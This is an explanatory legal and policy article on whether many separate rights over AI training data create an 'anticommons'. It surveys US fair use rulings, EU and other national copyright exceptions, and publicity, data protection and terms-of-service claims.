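# Do fragmented rights over training data create an anticommons for AI development?

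## What is an anticommons, and who says AI training data is one?

An anticommons is a resource that goes underused because many people can each block others from using it. The law professor Michael Heller developed the idea in *The Tragedy of the Anticommons* (1998) to explain why many storefronts in Moscow stood empty after communism while the street kiosks in front of them were full of goods. Legal scholars have since applied it to fields from environmental law to patents, and some now apply it to the data used to train artificial intelligence (AI) models. They argue that so many people own rights over the text, images and sound in this data that no developer, or only the richest, could collect all the permissions.

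In a commons, many people may use a resource and nobody may keep anyone else out, so they use it too much. Heller's examples are depleted fisheries and overgrazed fields. In an anticommons, several owners each hold a right to exclude others, and nobody has an effective right to use the resource. Privatisation in Russia had split the rights over a single shop among owners, users, regulators and a Soviet-era type of holder that carried the building on its balance sheet. Heller counted thirteen governmental and quasi-governmental bodies that helped decide how commercial property could be used. A merchant might get approval from twelve of them and still be refused by the last. Heller added that once rights are split up like this, gathering them back into a usable bundle "can be brutal and slow".

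In *Reevaluating the Evidence for Anticommons in Transition Russia* (2010), Brian Sawers disputed the Moscow story, arguing that kiosks flourished for more ordinary reasons. A kiosk costs less than a shop, and small Russian firms could hardly borrow. Staying small also helped traders avoid taxes, officials who wanted bribes, and organised crime. Informal selling dominates retail in most low-income countries, few of which have property rights as tangled as Moscow's, at least in their cities. Nor did anyone have a figure for how many storefronts stood empty. Sawers also argued that although the number of people with a veto is a matter of fact, calling a resource "underused" is a judgement, so a commentator who thinks a resource underused can find an anticommons wherever several people hold a veto over it. The same problem applies to studies of training data, where a long list of owners and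 a disappointing outcome do not establish that the owners caused it.

### What training consumes

The argument that AI faces an anticommons starts from the quantity of material used in training. Developers of a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, first split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, the model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the error in its predictions. Post-training adapts the model to particular tasks, often with the help of human ratings. Cooper, Martens and colleagues (2025) note in *The Law and Economics of Generative AI and Copyright* that pre-training typically takes vast amounts of data and most of the computing power, while post-training needs much less computation.

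Training datasets have grown quickly. About 432 billion of the roughly 499 billion tokens in the training data for GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, came from the web, according to *Between Copyright and Computer Science* (Desai and Riedl, 2024). Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, about thirty times GPT-3's total. Companies often keep the make-up of their data confidential, so figures for later models are harder to find. A common source is Common Crawl, a publicly downloadable archive of web pages, whose release for November and December 2023 alone held 3.35 billion pages. Image generators draw on collections such as LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion links to captioned pictures. Desai and Riedl also cite press reports that Suno and Udio, two companies whose software generates songs, had admitted to training on unlicensed music.

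No single owner could supply all the training data for a large general model. Writing in the online magazine *ProMarket* in November 2025, the copyright scholar Matthew Sag cites a calculation he made with Peter Yu that the *New York Times* would need about 316,000 years to produce the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3. That implies an output of roughly 47 million tokens a year. Sag adds that even this much text from one newspaper would be unsuitable, because a general model needs variety as well as volume.

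The variety of owners comes from ordinary people. Under US law, copyright attaches to a creative work as soon as its author fixes it in tangible form, without registration. Someone can therefore own the copyright in a product review or a holiday photograph without ever having thought about it. Sag estimates that AI models have been trained on the works of millions of copyright owners, perhaps tens or hundreds of millions. Developers could trace few of them. Cooper and colleagues report that fewer than one in a thousand entries in LAION-5B include any licence information. Although the data are valuable in bulk, Sag reckons that any one book or post contributes approximately nothing to the finished model, so a developer has little reason to spend even an hour tracing its author.

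### Who has made the claim

Shelby Ponton's *The Tragedy of the AI Anticommons* (2024) makes the anticommons argument most directly. The law review article, which presents itself as the first on the subject, holds that AI has an "anticommons weakness". If the millions of people whose intellectual property has trained AI models could all enforce their rights to exclude, "it could signal the end of AI before we know it". Courts have yet to settle whether those rights are effective. Ponton also treats AI itself as the resource that would go underused, whereas under Heller's model it would be the data. Data could be underused without holding back AI, since developers might leave many works untouched and still build good models. Ponton's proposed remedies include compulsory licensing and a device borrowed from bankruptcy law.

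In *Copyright Thicket and President Trump's AI Training Data Solution* (July 2025), Dennis Crouch suggests that AI developers face a "copyright thicket" that could require millions of individual permissions, and links the idea to Heller's anticommons. Crouch is comparing this to a patent thicket, a set of overlapping patents with several owners that a product's maker must get through, and thinks the copyright kind is worse. A patent generally lasts twenty years from filing, and most often one company holds it throughout. Copyrights run for generations and usually change hands several times, often with no record of the transfer, so even a developer who is willing to pay may not find out whom to pay. Collective licences could, in Crouch's view, solve the problem, which Crouch considers real "if you imagine individual license negotiations" with every owner.

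Desai and Riedl, a law professor and a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, borrow another of Heller's phrases, the title of his 2008 book *The Gridlock Economy*. Their example is music in film and television. A producer who cleared a song for broadcast but not for video or streaming may find years later that nobody can stream the show. Desai and Riedl expect "a ball of confusion and litigation" if owners could likewise allow their data for one kind of training and forbid it for another. They say researchers may have to pay for access to books, but material on the open web should be free to use in training unless it sits behind a paywall.

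The argument reached a much larger audience on 23 July 2025, when President Donald Trump spoke at an AI summit in Washington. Publishers Weekly's *Trump's AI Action Plan Would Nuke Copyright Law* (2025) reports that Trump said a country could not have a successful AI programme if developers had to pay for every article and book, because "it's not doable". He argued that developers should be able to use published writing without first negotiating thousands of contracts. Officials later told reporters that the courts should decide the legal question. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) took the same position in March 2026. It says the administration believes that training on copyrighted works is lawful but wants judges to decide, and it asks Congress to consider letting rights holders bargain collectively.

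By September 2026 the government was backing OpenAI in court against the New York Times (ABC News, *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case*, 2026). Albanese (2026), in *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*, quotes the Justice Department's warning that a duty to take out paid licences would "put U.S. AI companies at a competitive disadvantage". Trump had complained about the number of deals, but the Justice Department's objection, as quoted there, is to having to pay while foreign rivals do not. That objection would apply equally if a single company owned every book and web page in the world, so Heller's theory does not support it.

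Rights holders reject this picture but concede part of it. In *Collective Management*, a paper for the Copyright Clearance Center, which sells licences on behalf of publishers and authors, Gervais and Finlay (2026) accept that layers of ownership and high transaction costs (the costs of making a deal, apart from the price) complicate licensing. They propose a body that licenses many owners' works together. *Position* (2026), a paper on infringement during training, calls transaction costs "a market design problem, not a legal justification" for taking data without permission. In *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone*, Kupferschmid (2026) argues the title's claim on behalf of the Copyright Alliance, a group that represents copyright owners. Newspapers that are suing OpenAI also attacked the Justice Department's position, as MediaPost's *Newspapers* (2026) reported.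 Both camps accept that there are very many owners. They disagree about whether somebody can build a market that copes with the number, and about who should bear the cost if nobody does.

*Representative Litigation Settlement Agreements in Artificial Intelligence Copyright Infringement Disputes* (Lou, 2026) describes *Bartz v. Anthropic* as a tragedy of the anticommons. The case was a class action by authors over books that the AI company Anthropic had downloaded from pirate libraries, and it settled for $1.5 billion. According to Lou, both sides based arguments on the cost of reaching so many owners. Anthropic argued that this cost proved the market had failed, which favoured letting the company train without a licence. The authors replied that the same cost kept any one of them from suing alone, so they needed to sue as a class.

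### Many small vetoes, or one large refusal

The word "gridlock" can cover two different problems, and Desai and Riedl's article describes both. One is the tangle of music rights. The other is large owners who refuse access or charge too much. The article objects that the *New York Times*, CNN, Reuters and the BBC have blocked AI companies' crawlers, the programs that copy web pages automatically, and it warns that large copyright businesses will become gatekeepers who overcharge. But a newspaper that refuses is a single owner. Its refusal may be unwise, or a bid for a better price, but a developer knows whom to call and can settle the matter with one contract. OpenAI has signed such contracts with the Associated Press, Axel Springer, News Corp and Condé Nast, among others.

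An anticommons needs several holders, each with a right to forbid the use. Training data has millions of holders, and hardly any of them has a claim big enough to be worth negotiating over. A developer can't strike one deal with everyone who wrote several billion web pages. Some would agree for nothing, some would refuse, and most would never answer. A body that pools rights spares a developer the search for a million small owners, but it does little about one large owner who refuses, and may even strengthen that owner's bargaining position. Fifty publishers with big archives fall somewhere between these two problems, but most disputes in the news clearly involve one or the other.

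Counting copyright owners can also mislead, because the person who owns a work may not control access to it. Reddit, the discussion site, does not own what its users write, but its terms let it pass their posts on for AI training. Google and OpenAI have each made a deal with Reddit instead of with the millions of people who wrote the posts. Sag thinks these contracts are more about reliable access than copyright, since a company in Reddit's position could not sue for infringement.

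### Three tests

Whether fragmented rights really create an anticommons in AI development comes down to three questions.

1. Do many holders have claims that can really stop the use?
2. Do developers leave data unused, or pay more for it than a single owner would charge?
3. Does the burden fall harder on small developers than on large ones?

The first depends partly on the law. If US courts decide that training is fair use, the doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying, then many apparent vetoes under copyright disappear, though other kinds of claims might survive. It also depends on how much one refusal can block. In Moscow, one official's refusal could keep the whole shop shut, but a blogger who refuses removes only a few thousand tokens out of trillions, and training goes ahead without them. Small vetoes therefore hinder training only when together they remove enough data. Where the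 law requires permission in advance, an owner nobody can find has the same effect as one who refuses.

The second question compares separate owners with a single owner, not with free data. Any price is higher than nothing, so the fact that licences cost money shows only that the data have owners. The anticommons theory predicts that separate owners who each set a fee will together ask for more than one owner would, or that the deals will not happen at all. Sawers's objection applies especially to this test. When data go unused, somebody still has to show that the reason was the number of owners rather than poor quality or one publisher's paywall.

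Heller's definition doesn't require a yes to the third question, whether the burden falls more heavily on small developers, since an anticommons could hamper a giant and a start-up equally. But much of the claim's political force comes from this question, and the mechanism is plausible, because finding owners and drafting contracts costs about the same whether a developer has ten customers or a hundred million. ProMarket's *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access* (2025) warns of a patchwork of private deals that "favors firms with deep pockets and legal infrastructure". Cooper and colleagues see a similar bias in legal uncertainty, which favours companies with large legal teams. Showing that small developers are hit harder would not settle the other two questions, however, because one big publisher could shut them out by selling its archive only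 for a nine-figure sum, even without an anticommons.

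## Can copyright owners stop their works being used for training?

Copyright can produce an anticommons only if owners have a legal right to refuse and a way to enforce it. Training involves copying, because developers download and store works before turning them into tokens. Most countries give authors control over copying, so an owner's power to refuse depends mainly on the exceptions in each country's law. As of December 2026, those exceptions differ widely, and American courts are still deciding how theirs applies to training.

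Even when no exception applies, copyright can be impractical to enforce. In the United States, the owner of a domestic work has to register it with the Copyright Office before suing. Statutory damages ordinarily run from $750 to $30,000 per work, and can reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, but they generally go only to owners who registered before the copying began. Someone who hadn't registered a product review by then would have to prove an actual loss, which would be tiny if Sag is right that any one post contributes approximately nothing to a model.

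Copyright owners who win in court aren't guaranteed an order to stop the use, either. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case whose test courts also apply to copyright, the Supreme Court held that judges may award money and let the use continue. The United States therefore has far fewer vetoes than copyright owners. The owners who can seriously threaten a developer are mostly publishers, record companies and professional authors with registered works.

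### The two rulings of June 2025

American developers rely on fair use. A judge weighs four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the original's market. A user does better on the first factor if the use is "transformative", which roughly means it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original.

Judge William Alsup, of the federal trial court in San Francisco, ruled on *Bartz v. Anthropic* on 23 June 2025. Anthropic had bought printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. It had also downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries. Alsup held that training Claude models on books was "exceedingly transformative" and a fair use, and that scanning the purchased books was also fair use, but that keeping the pirated copies in a permanent library was not. The case settled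 before an appeal court could review these rulings. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the settlement won final court approval in July 2026.

The plaintiffs in *Bartz* also argued that unlicensed training deprived them of an emerging market in training licences. Anthropic replied that the cost of reaching so many owners made such a market impossible. Alsup assumed, without deciding, that the market could develop, but held that it was "not one the Copyright Act entitles Authors to exploit".

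Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria, of the same court, decided *Kadrey v. Meta*. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on books from pirate libraries. Meta won, but Chhabria stressed that this was because these authors had made the wrong arguments and offered too little evidence. He thought that training without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances, because a model can flood the market with competing books even if it copies none of them. Alsup had rejected that theory, known as market dilution, and compared it to complaining that schools teach children to write. Under Chhabria's approach an owner has a veto only after proving dilution, which takes data and expert witnesses that a lone blogger, unlike a large publisher, can't afford.

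The *Kadrey* record also contains some direct evidence about fragmented rights. Meta had looked into licensing books and found that the right to license them for AI training generally belonged to individual authors rather than publishers. Chhabria was still not persuaded that rulings against developers would halt the technology. If the books were as necessary as the companies claimed, he wrote, "they will figure out a way to compensate copyright holders for it".

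### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The first American appeal court ruling on AI training concerned a relatively simple product, a legal search engine built by Ross Intelligence. Ross's main rival was Westlaw, a database owned by Thomson Reuters. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a judgment. Nobody owns the judgments, but Thomson Reuters claims copyright in the headnotes. Ross asked for a licence to train on Westlaw's content and Thomson Reuters refused, according to the law firm Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025).

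Ross then hired LegalEase to write about 25,000 training memos. Each memo set out a legal question and four to six passages from judgments, which the writers graded great, good, topical or irrelevant. The program learned from these examples which passages answer which questions. The writers used thousands of headnotes to frame the questions, and the passages they graded "great" were most often those Westlaw had linked to the same headnote. The trial court found that 2,243 of the questions followed a headnote so closely that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying.

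Ross advertised itself as an alternative to Westlaw, and some law firms switched. It closed its platform in 2021 and blamed the cost of the lawsuit, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*.

On 29 September 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use of them was not fair use. Ross had pointed out that its customers never saw a headnote, but the court thought this made little difference because Westlaw and Ross both used headnotes to help people find relevant law. Brinsa quotes the court's conclusion that the use was "minimally transformative, at best".

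Ross also relied on older cases in which courts had excused copying that happened behind the scenes. Google had lawfully scanned whole libraries for a search tool that could lead readers to buy the books, whereas Ross wanted to replace Westlaw. Software companies had lawfully copied rivals' code when they needed to do so to reach functional parts that copyright doesn't protect. Ross didn't need to copy the headnotes, because it could have written its own questions from about ten million judgments, and the court wrote that, "unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying."

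That sentence could matter a great deal to other developers. A company training a general model might argue that, unlike Ross, it has no free substitute for the books and web pages it copies. The argument has some force, but the software cases concerned access to material that nobody owned, while a language model learns partly from authors' expression, which copyright protects.

On the fourth factor, the court found that Ross was building a substitute for Westlaw. According to Mills, it also described the sale of licences to train on headnotes as a "rapidly developing" market. Thomson Reuters had already trained its own products on headnotes, including a search function called WestSearch Plus, and the court concluded that the absence of licences to outsiders did not disprove the existence of a market. An owner can therefore refuse to license a rival and still argue that the rival has harmed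 a training market.

Mills overstates the ruling by presenting the existence of a licensing market as enough to defeat fair use. In summarizing its reasons, the court relies on the similarity of purpose and on Ross's plan to compete directly. The training market was a further reason to reject a fair use claim that was already failing.

The court also expressly said that Ross's system was not generative AI. The search engine returned passages from existing judgments and wrote nothing new, so the court could treat the dispute as "no more than an ordinary copyright case". A chatbot produces new text for many purposes, which gives its developer a better argument that its use of copyrighted works is transformative. Before the hearing, Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, pointed to two other differences from the suits against Anthropic, Meta and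 OpenAI. Legal summaries are not very creative, and Ross competed with Westlaw more directly than a chatbot competes with a novel.

Interest groups quickly disagreed about how far the ruling reaches. The Copyright Alliance's *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) argues that the ruling should concern companies sued over generative AI. *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), from Authors Alliance, which favours wide access to writing, calls the decision "a disservice to fair use". The decision binds federal trial courts only in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands. Judges in California and New York, where many of the generative AI suits are pending, may choose whether to follow it. According to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026), American courts had not settled the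 question as of 5 November 2026.

*Ross* is a poor example of an anticommons. A single company owned all the headnotes and refused to let a competitor use them, so the difficulty was not in gathering rights from many owners.

### Does each licence strengthen the veto?

The fourth factor includes harm to the potential market for a work, and judges disagree about whether a market in training licences counts. Some object that counting lost licence fees is circular, because anyone who copies without paying deprives the owner of a licence fee. If that fee counted as harm, the fourth factor would never favour the copier. Chhabria excluded lost licence fees in *Kadrey* for this reason, holding that they are not a recognised harm when the use is transformative.

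The usual reply is that some licensing markets are real and others are imaginary. *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994) concerned an oil company whose scientists photocopied journal articles. The federal appeal court in New York counted the publishers' lost fees because a clearing house already sold permission to photocopy. It limited the rule to markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". In *Ross*, fifteen law professors supported Thomson Reuters with a similar argument. Their *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors* (Aistars, Brauneis and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of analysis "Is Not Circular". Ross answered that headnotes have no commercial market of their own, so it could not have harmed one (Law360's *Westlaw Notes Uncopyrightable, AI Company Tells 3rd Circ* covers its appeal).

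Fair use is a defence, so the person copying has to prove it, and this burden can decide the result. Ross argued that Thomson Reuters had never sold headnotes as training data and never would. In 2023 the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, thought this raised a question for a jury. In February 2025 he changed his mind and ruled against Ross because, as Skadden explains, Ross had not given enough evidence that there was no potential market for licensing training data. It is difficult to prove that a market could never exist. For generative AI, JD Supra's *What Thomson Reuters v. Ross Does and Doesn't Say About Fair Use* calls the existence of such a market an "enormously complicated question".

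If courts count lost training fees as market harm, each licensing deal makes the next copyright owner's refusal more credible. When OpenAI pays one news publisher, other publishers can cite the payment as evidence of a market, both against OpenAI and against developers that have paid nobody. A developer that wants to keep its fair use defence then has a reason not to sign licences, or to describe them as contracts for access and technical help. The two California rulings would prevent this for generative models, since neither judge counted the fees. *Ross* doesn't directly contradict them, because the Third Circuit had already found the use barely transformative.

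The *Texaco* approach would also fail to help many of the owners who matter most to the anticommons argument. The court reasoned that a use is more fair where the user has no ready way to pay for it. The US Copyright Office applied the same idea to AI in a pre-publication report in May 2025. It wrote that the fourth factor will count against unlicensed training where licences are available, but may favour the developer where the barriers to licensing prove insurmountable for some kinds of work, because there is then no working market to harm.

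On this view, the veto is strongest for a large archive that one contract could cover and weakest for scattered posts and for orphan works, whose owners nobody can identify or find. A collecting society that signed up small owners would strengthen their position, because developers could then pay them. This is little help to a small developer in the meantime, since it may learn only after years of litigation which works had a market.

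### Opting out in the European Union

In the European Union, an owner has to object in advance. A 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining, the computer analysis of large bodies of material. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions copy works to mine them for scientific research, and owners cannot opt out. Article 4 lets anyone else, including companies, copy works for mining unless the owner has expressly reserved the right. Both exceptions cover only works that the person copying them can lawfully access.

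For works online, Article 4 calls for a reservation in an appropriate form, such as a machine-readable one. A publisher might put it in robots.txt, a file listing the pages that crawlers should not visit, or in the data attached to an image. A developer whose crawler finds no reservation may copy the page and keep the copy for as long as the analysis requires. If there is a reservation, the developer needs a licence. The EU's AI Act also requires companies that supply general-purpose models to adopt a policy for finding and respecting these reservations. A recital to the Act, which guides interpretation but is not binding, extends this duty to models trained outside the EU and sold inside it.

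Courts are still deciding what counts as a valid reservation. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued the German non-profit LAION for downloading one of his pictures while building the LAION-5B list. The photo agency that displayed the picture had prohibited automated copying in its website's terms, which were written in ordinary prose. A Hamburg court dismissed the claim in September 2024 under the research exception, although it suggested that a reservation in ordinary prose might be valid under the commercial exception. In December 2025 the higher court in Hamburg upheld the result. It did not accept that software could have read and obeyed such a reservation in 2021, when LAION made the copy.

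The opt-out removes much of the difficulty with owners nobody can find, because under Article 4 their silence allows the use. It can also reduce the number of people who make the decision, because whoever runs a website controls its robots.txt file. One photo agency can reserve the rights in millions of pictures, whatever the photographers would prefer. Large publishers can still easily block the use of their works.

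The exception may not cover everything that happens in training. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, decided on 11 November 2025, GEMA, the collecting society for German songwriters and composers, showed a Munich court that simple prompts made ChatGPT reproduce the lyrics of nine German songs. According to *AI, Copyright, and the Commons* (Hollich, 2026), a presentation for the non-profit Creative Commons, the court held that OpenAI had infringed copyright by storing the lyrics in the model and by reproducing them in its answers. The judges accepted that the exception covers copying a text to analyse it, but did not think it covers a lasting copy in the model's weights.

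The judgment was open to appeal. If it stands, owners have a claim over works that a model has memorised, even if they never opted out. Models tend to memorise texts that appear many times in their training data, such as famous lyrics, so most blog posts would be unaffected. Here too, a developer could have dealt with one organisation, because GEMA represents the songwriters together.

The issue reached the EU's Court of Justice in *Like Company v. Google*, in which a Hungarian news publisher complained that Google's chatbot gave users the substance of one of its articles. Hollich summarises the outcome as allowing training under the exception while leaving outputs open to infringement claims. This is hard to reconcile with a broad reading of the Munich judgment, though a court could still distinguish a temporary training copy from a text that the finished model can reproduce.

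### Britain, India, Japan and Singapore

Britain's copyright exception for text and data mining covers only non-commercial research, so a company that copies protected works in Britain to train a commercial model needs permission. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI, the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion, for training on its photographs without permission. Getty dropped this claim during the trial because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. It still argued that the model was an infringing copy that Stability had brought into the country. The High Court rejected this argument on 4 November 2025 because the model does not store copies of the photographs.

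*Getty* shows how easily a developer can avoid a national veto by training elsewhere. It also conflicts with the Munich ruling on whether a model contains the works it was trained on, although the evidence differed. GEMA could show a chatbot reproducing its members' lyrics, while the image model before the High Court did not store the photographs.

An Indian judge has come close to adopting the anticommons argument. The news agency ANI sued OpenAI for training ChatGPT on its reports, and on 24 July 2026 Justice Amit Bansal of the Delhi High Court refused to order OpenAI to stop while the case continues. He took the provisional view that training counts as fair dealing, which Indian law allows only for listed purposes. *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026) describes the ruling as the first Indian decision on whether training a language model infringes copyright.

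Thyagarajan reports in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* that Bansal held that developing language models would become economically unviable if training required licences from multiple sources. That may be true, but ANI is one agency, and a single contract would have covered its archive. Bansal also ruled before a trial could test evidence about the cost of licences. Verma, in *Has "private use" become an AI safe harbour?*, says the most consequential part of the judgment is that it extends a provision on private use to commercial training. ANI has appealed, arguing that India has fair dealing and not the broader American doctrine of fair use. On 15 September the court asked OpenAI to reply, according to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026).

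Japan and Singapore have settled most of the question by statute. Since 2019, Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act has let people use a work for purposes such as data analysis, so long as the aim is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings it expresses. The article covers commercial training and gives owners no opt-out, but it excludes uses that would unreasonably harm the owner's interests. Guidance from a government advisory body in 2024 gives the example of copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis. So even in Japan, owners who sell their works as training data can sometimes stop others from training on them without permission.

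Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 permits copying for "computational data analysis", including for commercial uses. The developer must have lawful access to the work, so it may not bypass a paywall. Contracts cannot override the exception, so a publisher cannot use its subscription terms to prohibit training.

The table sets out the position under copyright alone in December 2026.

| Place and use | Can the owner refuse? | Why |
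|---|---|---|
| US, search tool competing with its source | Yes, in the Third Circuit | *Ross* |
| US, keeping a library of pirated books | Disputed | Not fair use in *Bartz*; Meta's downloads for training were fair in *Kadrey* |
| US, training a generative model | Unsettled | Two trial judges found training fair, one of them only for lack of evidence; no appeal ruling |
| UK, commercial training inside the country | Yes | The exception covers only non-commercial research |
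| UK, model trained abroad | No | *Getty* |
| EU, commercial training | Only by opting out | Article 4 |
| EU, scientific research | No | Article 3 |
| Germany, lyrics a model has memorised | Yes, if the ruling stands | *GEMA* |
| India | No, for now | Interim order in *ANI*, under appeal |
| Japan | No, unless the use unreasonably harms the owner | Article 30-4 |
| Singapore | No, if the developer has lawful access | Copyright Act 2021 |

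## Which other rights attach to the same data?

A developer that wins its copyright case may still face other people's claims to the same files, because fair use is a defense only to copyright infringement. Botero Arcila, in *Who Owns Generative AI Training Data?*, divides the disputed interests into copyright, personal data protection and websites' terms of service. Lim, in *Polyphonic AI Regulation*, adds the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their name, face or voice.

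### Faces and voices

American publicity rights come mainly from state law. New York forbids using a living person's name, picture or voice for advertising or trade without written consent. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, covers imitations of a voice and also applies to companies that supply software made mainly to produce unauthorised ones. These laws mostly restrict using someone's identity in public to make money, so they are a poor fit for copying a recording into a training set, where nobody hears it.

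In *Lehrman v. Lovo*, the voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage allege that they sold recordings on the freelance site Fiverr to buyers who said they wanted them for research or as test scripts. They allege that Lovo, a company that sells synthetic speech, then offered copies of their voices under invented names. In July 2025 J. Paul Oetken, a federal trial judge in New York, let the actors pursue claims under the state's publicity and consumer protection laws. He dismissed most of their copyright claims, because copyright in a sound recording doesn't stop anyone from imitating the sound, and because the actors had not explained how training on the recordings infringed. The surviving publicity claim concerns the voices Lovo sold, so it doesn't settle whether the actors could have stopped the training itself.

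In the 1980s, Ford's advertising agency licensed a song that Bette Midler had recorded. When Midler declined to sing it for a commercial, the agency hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, held in 1988 that this violated Midler's rights under California law, despite the song licence. Singers have done worse when the defendant used the recording itself. In *Laws v. Sony Music* (2006), the same court held that copyright law displaced the singer Debra Laws's publicity claim against Sony, which had licensed a sample of her voice from her record company.

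Proposed laws would strengthen control over imitations more than control over training. The NO FAKES bill, which members of the US Congress reintroduced in April 2025, would create a nationwide right over realistic digital replicas of a person's voice or appearance. Denmark's government proposed in 2025 to amend its copyright act so that people could demand the removal of realistic imitations of their face, body or voice. A company with a general model could train on a million faces and still comply by preventing its product from imitating any of them, but a company that sells cloned voices could not do this because imitation is its product.

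### Personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, including what they or others have posted in public. Anyone who processes such data needs one of a short list of legal grounds. Consent is one, but no developer could collect it from everybody mentioned on the web, so developers usually rely on "legitimate interests". They must show that they have a lawful interest, that they need the data to pursue it, and that the rights of the people concerned don't outweigh it. People may object to the processing and, in some circumstances, demand that their data be erased.

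Italy's data protection authority was the first to act, temporarily banning ChatGPT in March 2023, partly because it saw no legal basis for collecting personal data on such a scale for training. Botero Arcila recounts that OpenAI restored the service after publishing fuller information and adding an objection form that required people to supply prompts that made the model mention them. The authority later fined OpenAI €15 million, and the company challenged the fine in court.

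In 2025, two German courts refused to stop Meta from training AI on the public posts of adults who use Facebook and Instagram. The higher regional court in Cologne rejected a consumer organisation's application on 23 May. It provisionally accepted Meta's legitimate interest, noting that Meta had told users about the plan and that they could object or make their posts private. In August a court in Schleswig rejected a similar application from a Dutch foundation because the matter was not urgent. Both were interim proceedings, so neither court finally decided whether the training was legal.

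The Cologne approach lets people opt out, much as Article 4 does for copyright owners, but it works less well for people without accounts. If a friend names them in a post, Meta doesn't notify them, and they may never learn that there is anything to object to. The post may also mention an illness. The GDPR restricts the use of data about health, religion, politics and sexuality more strictly, and legitimate interests alone don't justify using it. The Cologne judges thought that, for third parties, this restriction took effect only once the person concerned asked for removal.

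The European Commission wants to write the developers' position into law. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, would state in the GDPR that legitimate interests can justify developing AI, and would give people an unconditional right to object. It would also excuse developers for sensitive data that remains in a training set despite their efforts to keep it out.

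A request for erasure is harder to carry out than an objection made before training begins. A developer can delete a person's data from its files and block answers that mention them, but the data has already changed the model's weights. Researchers have no dependable way to remove one person's influence from a large model, and retraining it for each request would be far too expensive. In practice, most people who ask for erasure can expect a filter on the model's answers.

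The United States has no general federal privacy statute, but regulators and individuals have brought narrower claims against training. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete face recognition models trained on customers' pictures, after the company had misled them about the feature. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects a voiceprint or a scan of someone's face geometry, and individuals can sue for $1,000, or $5,000 if the violation was intentional or reckless.

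The Illinois law also led to lawsuits against companies that used pictures with the photographers' permission. In 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a set of about a million pictures from Flickr with measurements of the faces, to help developers make face recognition less biased. The photographers had chosen Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse a work on stated terms, but the people in the pictures had not agreed to the use. Some of them sued, and in 2020 a federal judge in Chicago allowed the main claims against IBM to proceed. Microsoft and Amazon, which had obtained the dataset, won their cases in 2022 because the relevant conduct had not taken place in Illinois.

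### Terms of service and technical barriers

Many websites forbid automated copying in their terms of service, and the operator can try to enforce those terms even if it owns no copyright in the pages. The terms bind only those who have agreed to them. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (Atkinson, 2025) attributes their loose enforcement to uncertainty about when someone has agreed. A person who ticks a box to open an account has plainly agreed, but a crawler that follows a link to a public page may not have.

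American copyright law can also override such terms. Section 301 of the Copyright Act preempts, or displaces, state-law claims that protect rights equivalent to copyright. A claim survives if it has an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether a contract alone supplies that element, as Skadden (2024) notes.

Judge Alsup, who later decided *Bartz*, took a broader approach when the social network X sued Bright Data, a company that scrapes websites and sells the results. In May 2024 he dismissed X's claims because X's terms conflicted with the purposes of copyright law as a whole. *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, calls this a smart way to avoid Ninth Circuit decisions that let contract claims survive Section 301. Users own their posts and choose to make them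 public, but X's terms would have given the company "de facto copyright ownership" of them (quoted by Courthouse News). Alsup added that X was evidently not protecting its users' privacy, since it would let others copy their posts "so long as it gets paid".

The judge later let X pursue a narrower complaint that scrapers had overloaded its servers, according to MediaPost's *X Corp. Can Revive Scraping Battle With Bright Data, Judge Rules*. X and Bright Data reported a settlement in principle in June 2025 (Eslinger 2025, *X Nears Deal In Contract, Antitrust Fight With Data Scraper*).

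Judge Trina Thompson, of the same San Francisco court, reached a different result in March 2026 in Reddit's suit against Anthropic for scraping posts to train Claude. Reddit had sued in a California state court for breach of contract, unjust enrichment, interference with its servers, interference with its contracts with users, and unfair competition. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that these were really copyright claims. Thompson held that copyright law displaced none of them and sent the case back to state court. Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted* (2026) explains that she treated the privacy promised to Reddit's users in their contracts as a separate right, unrelated to copying.

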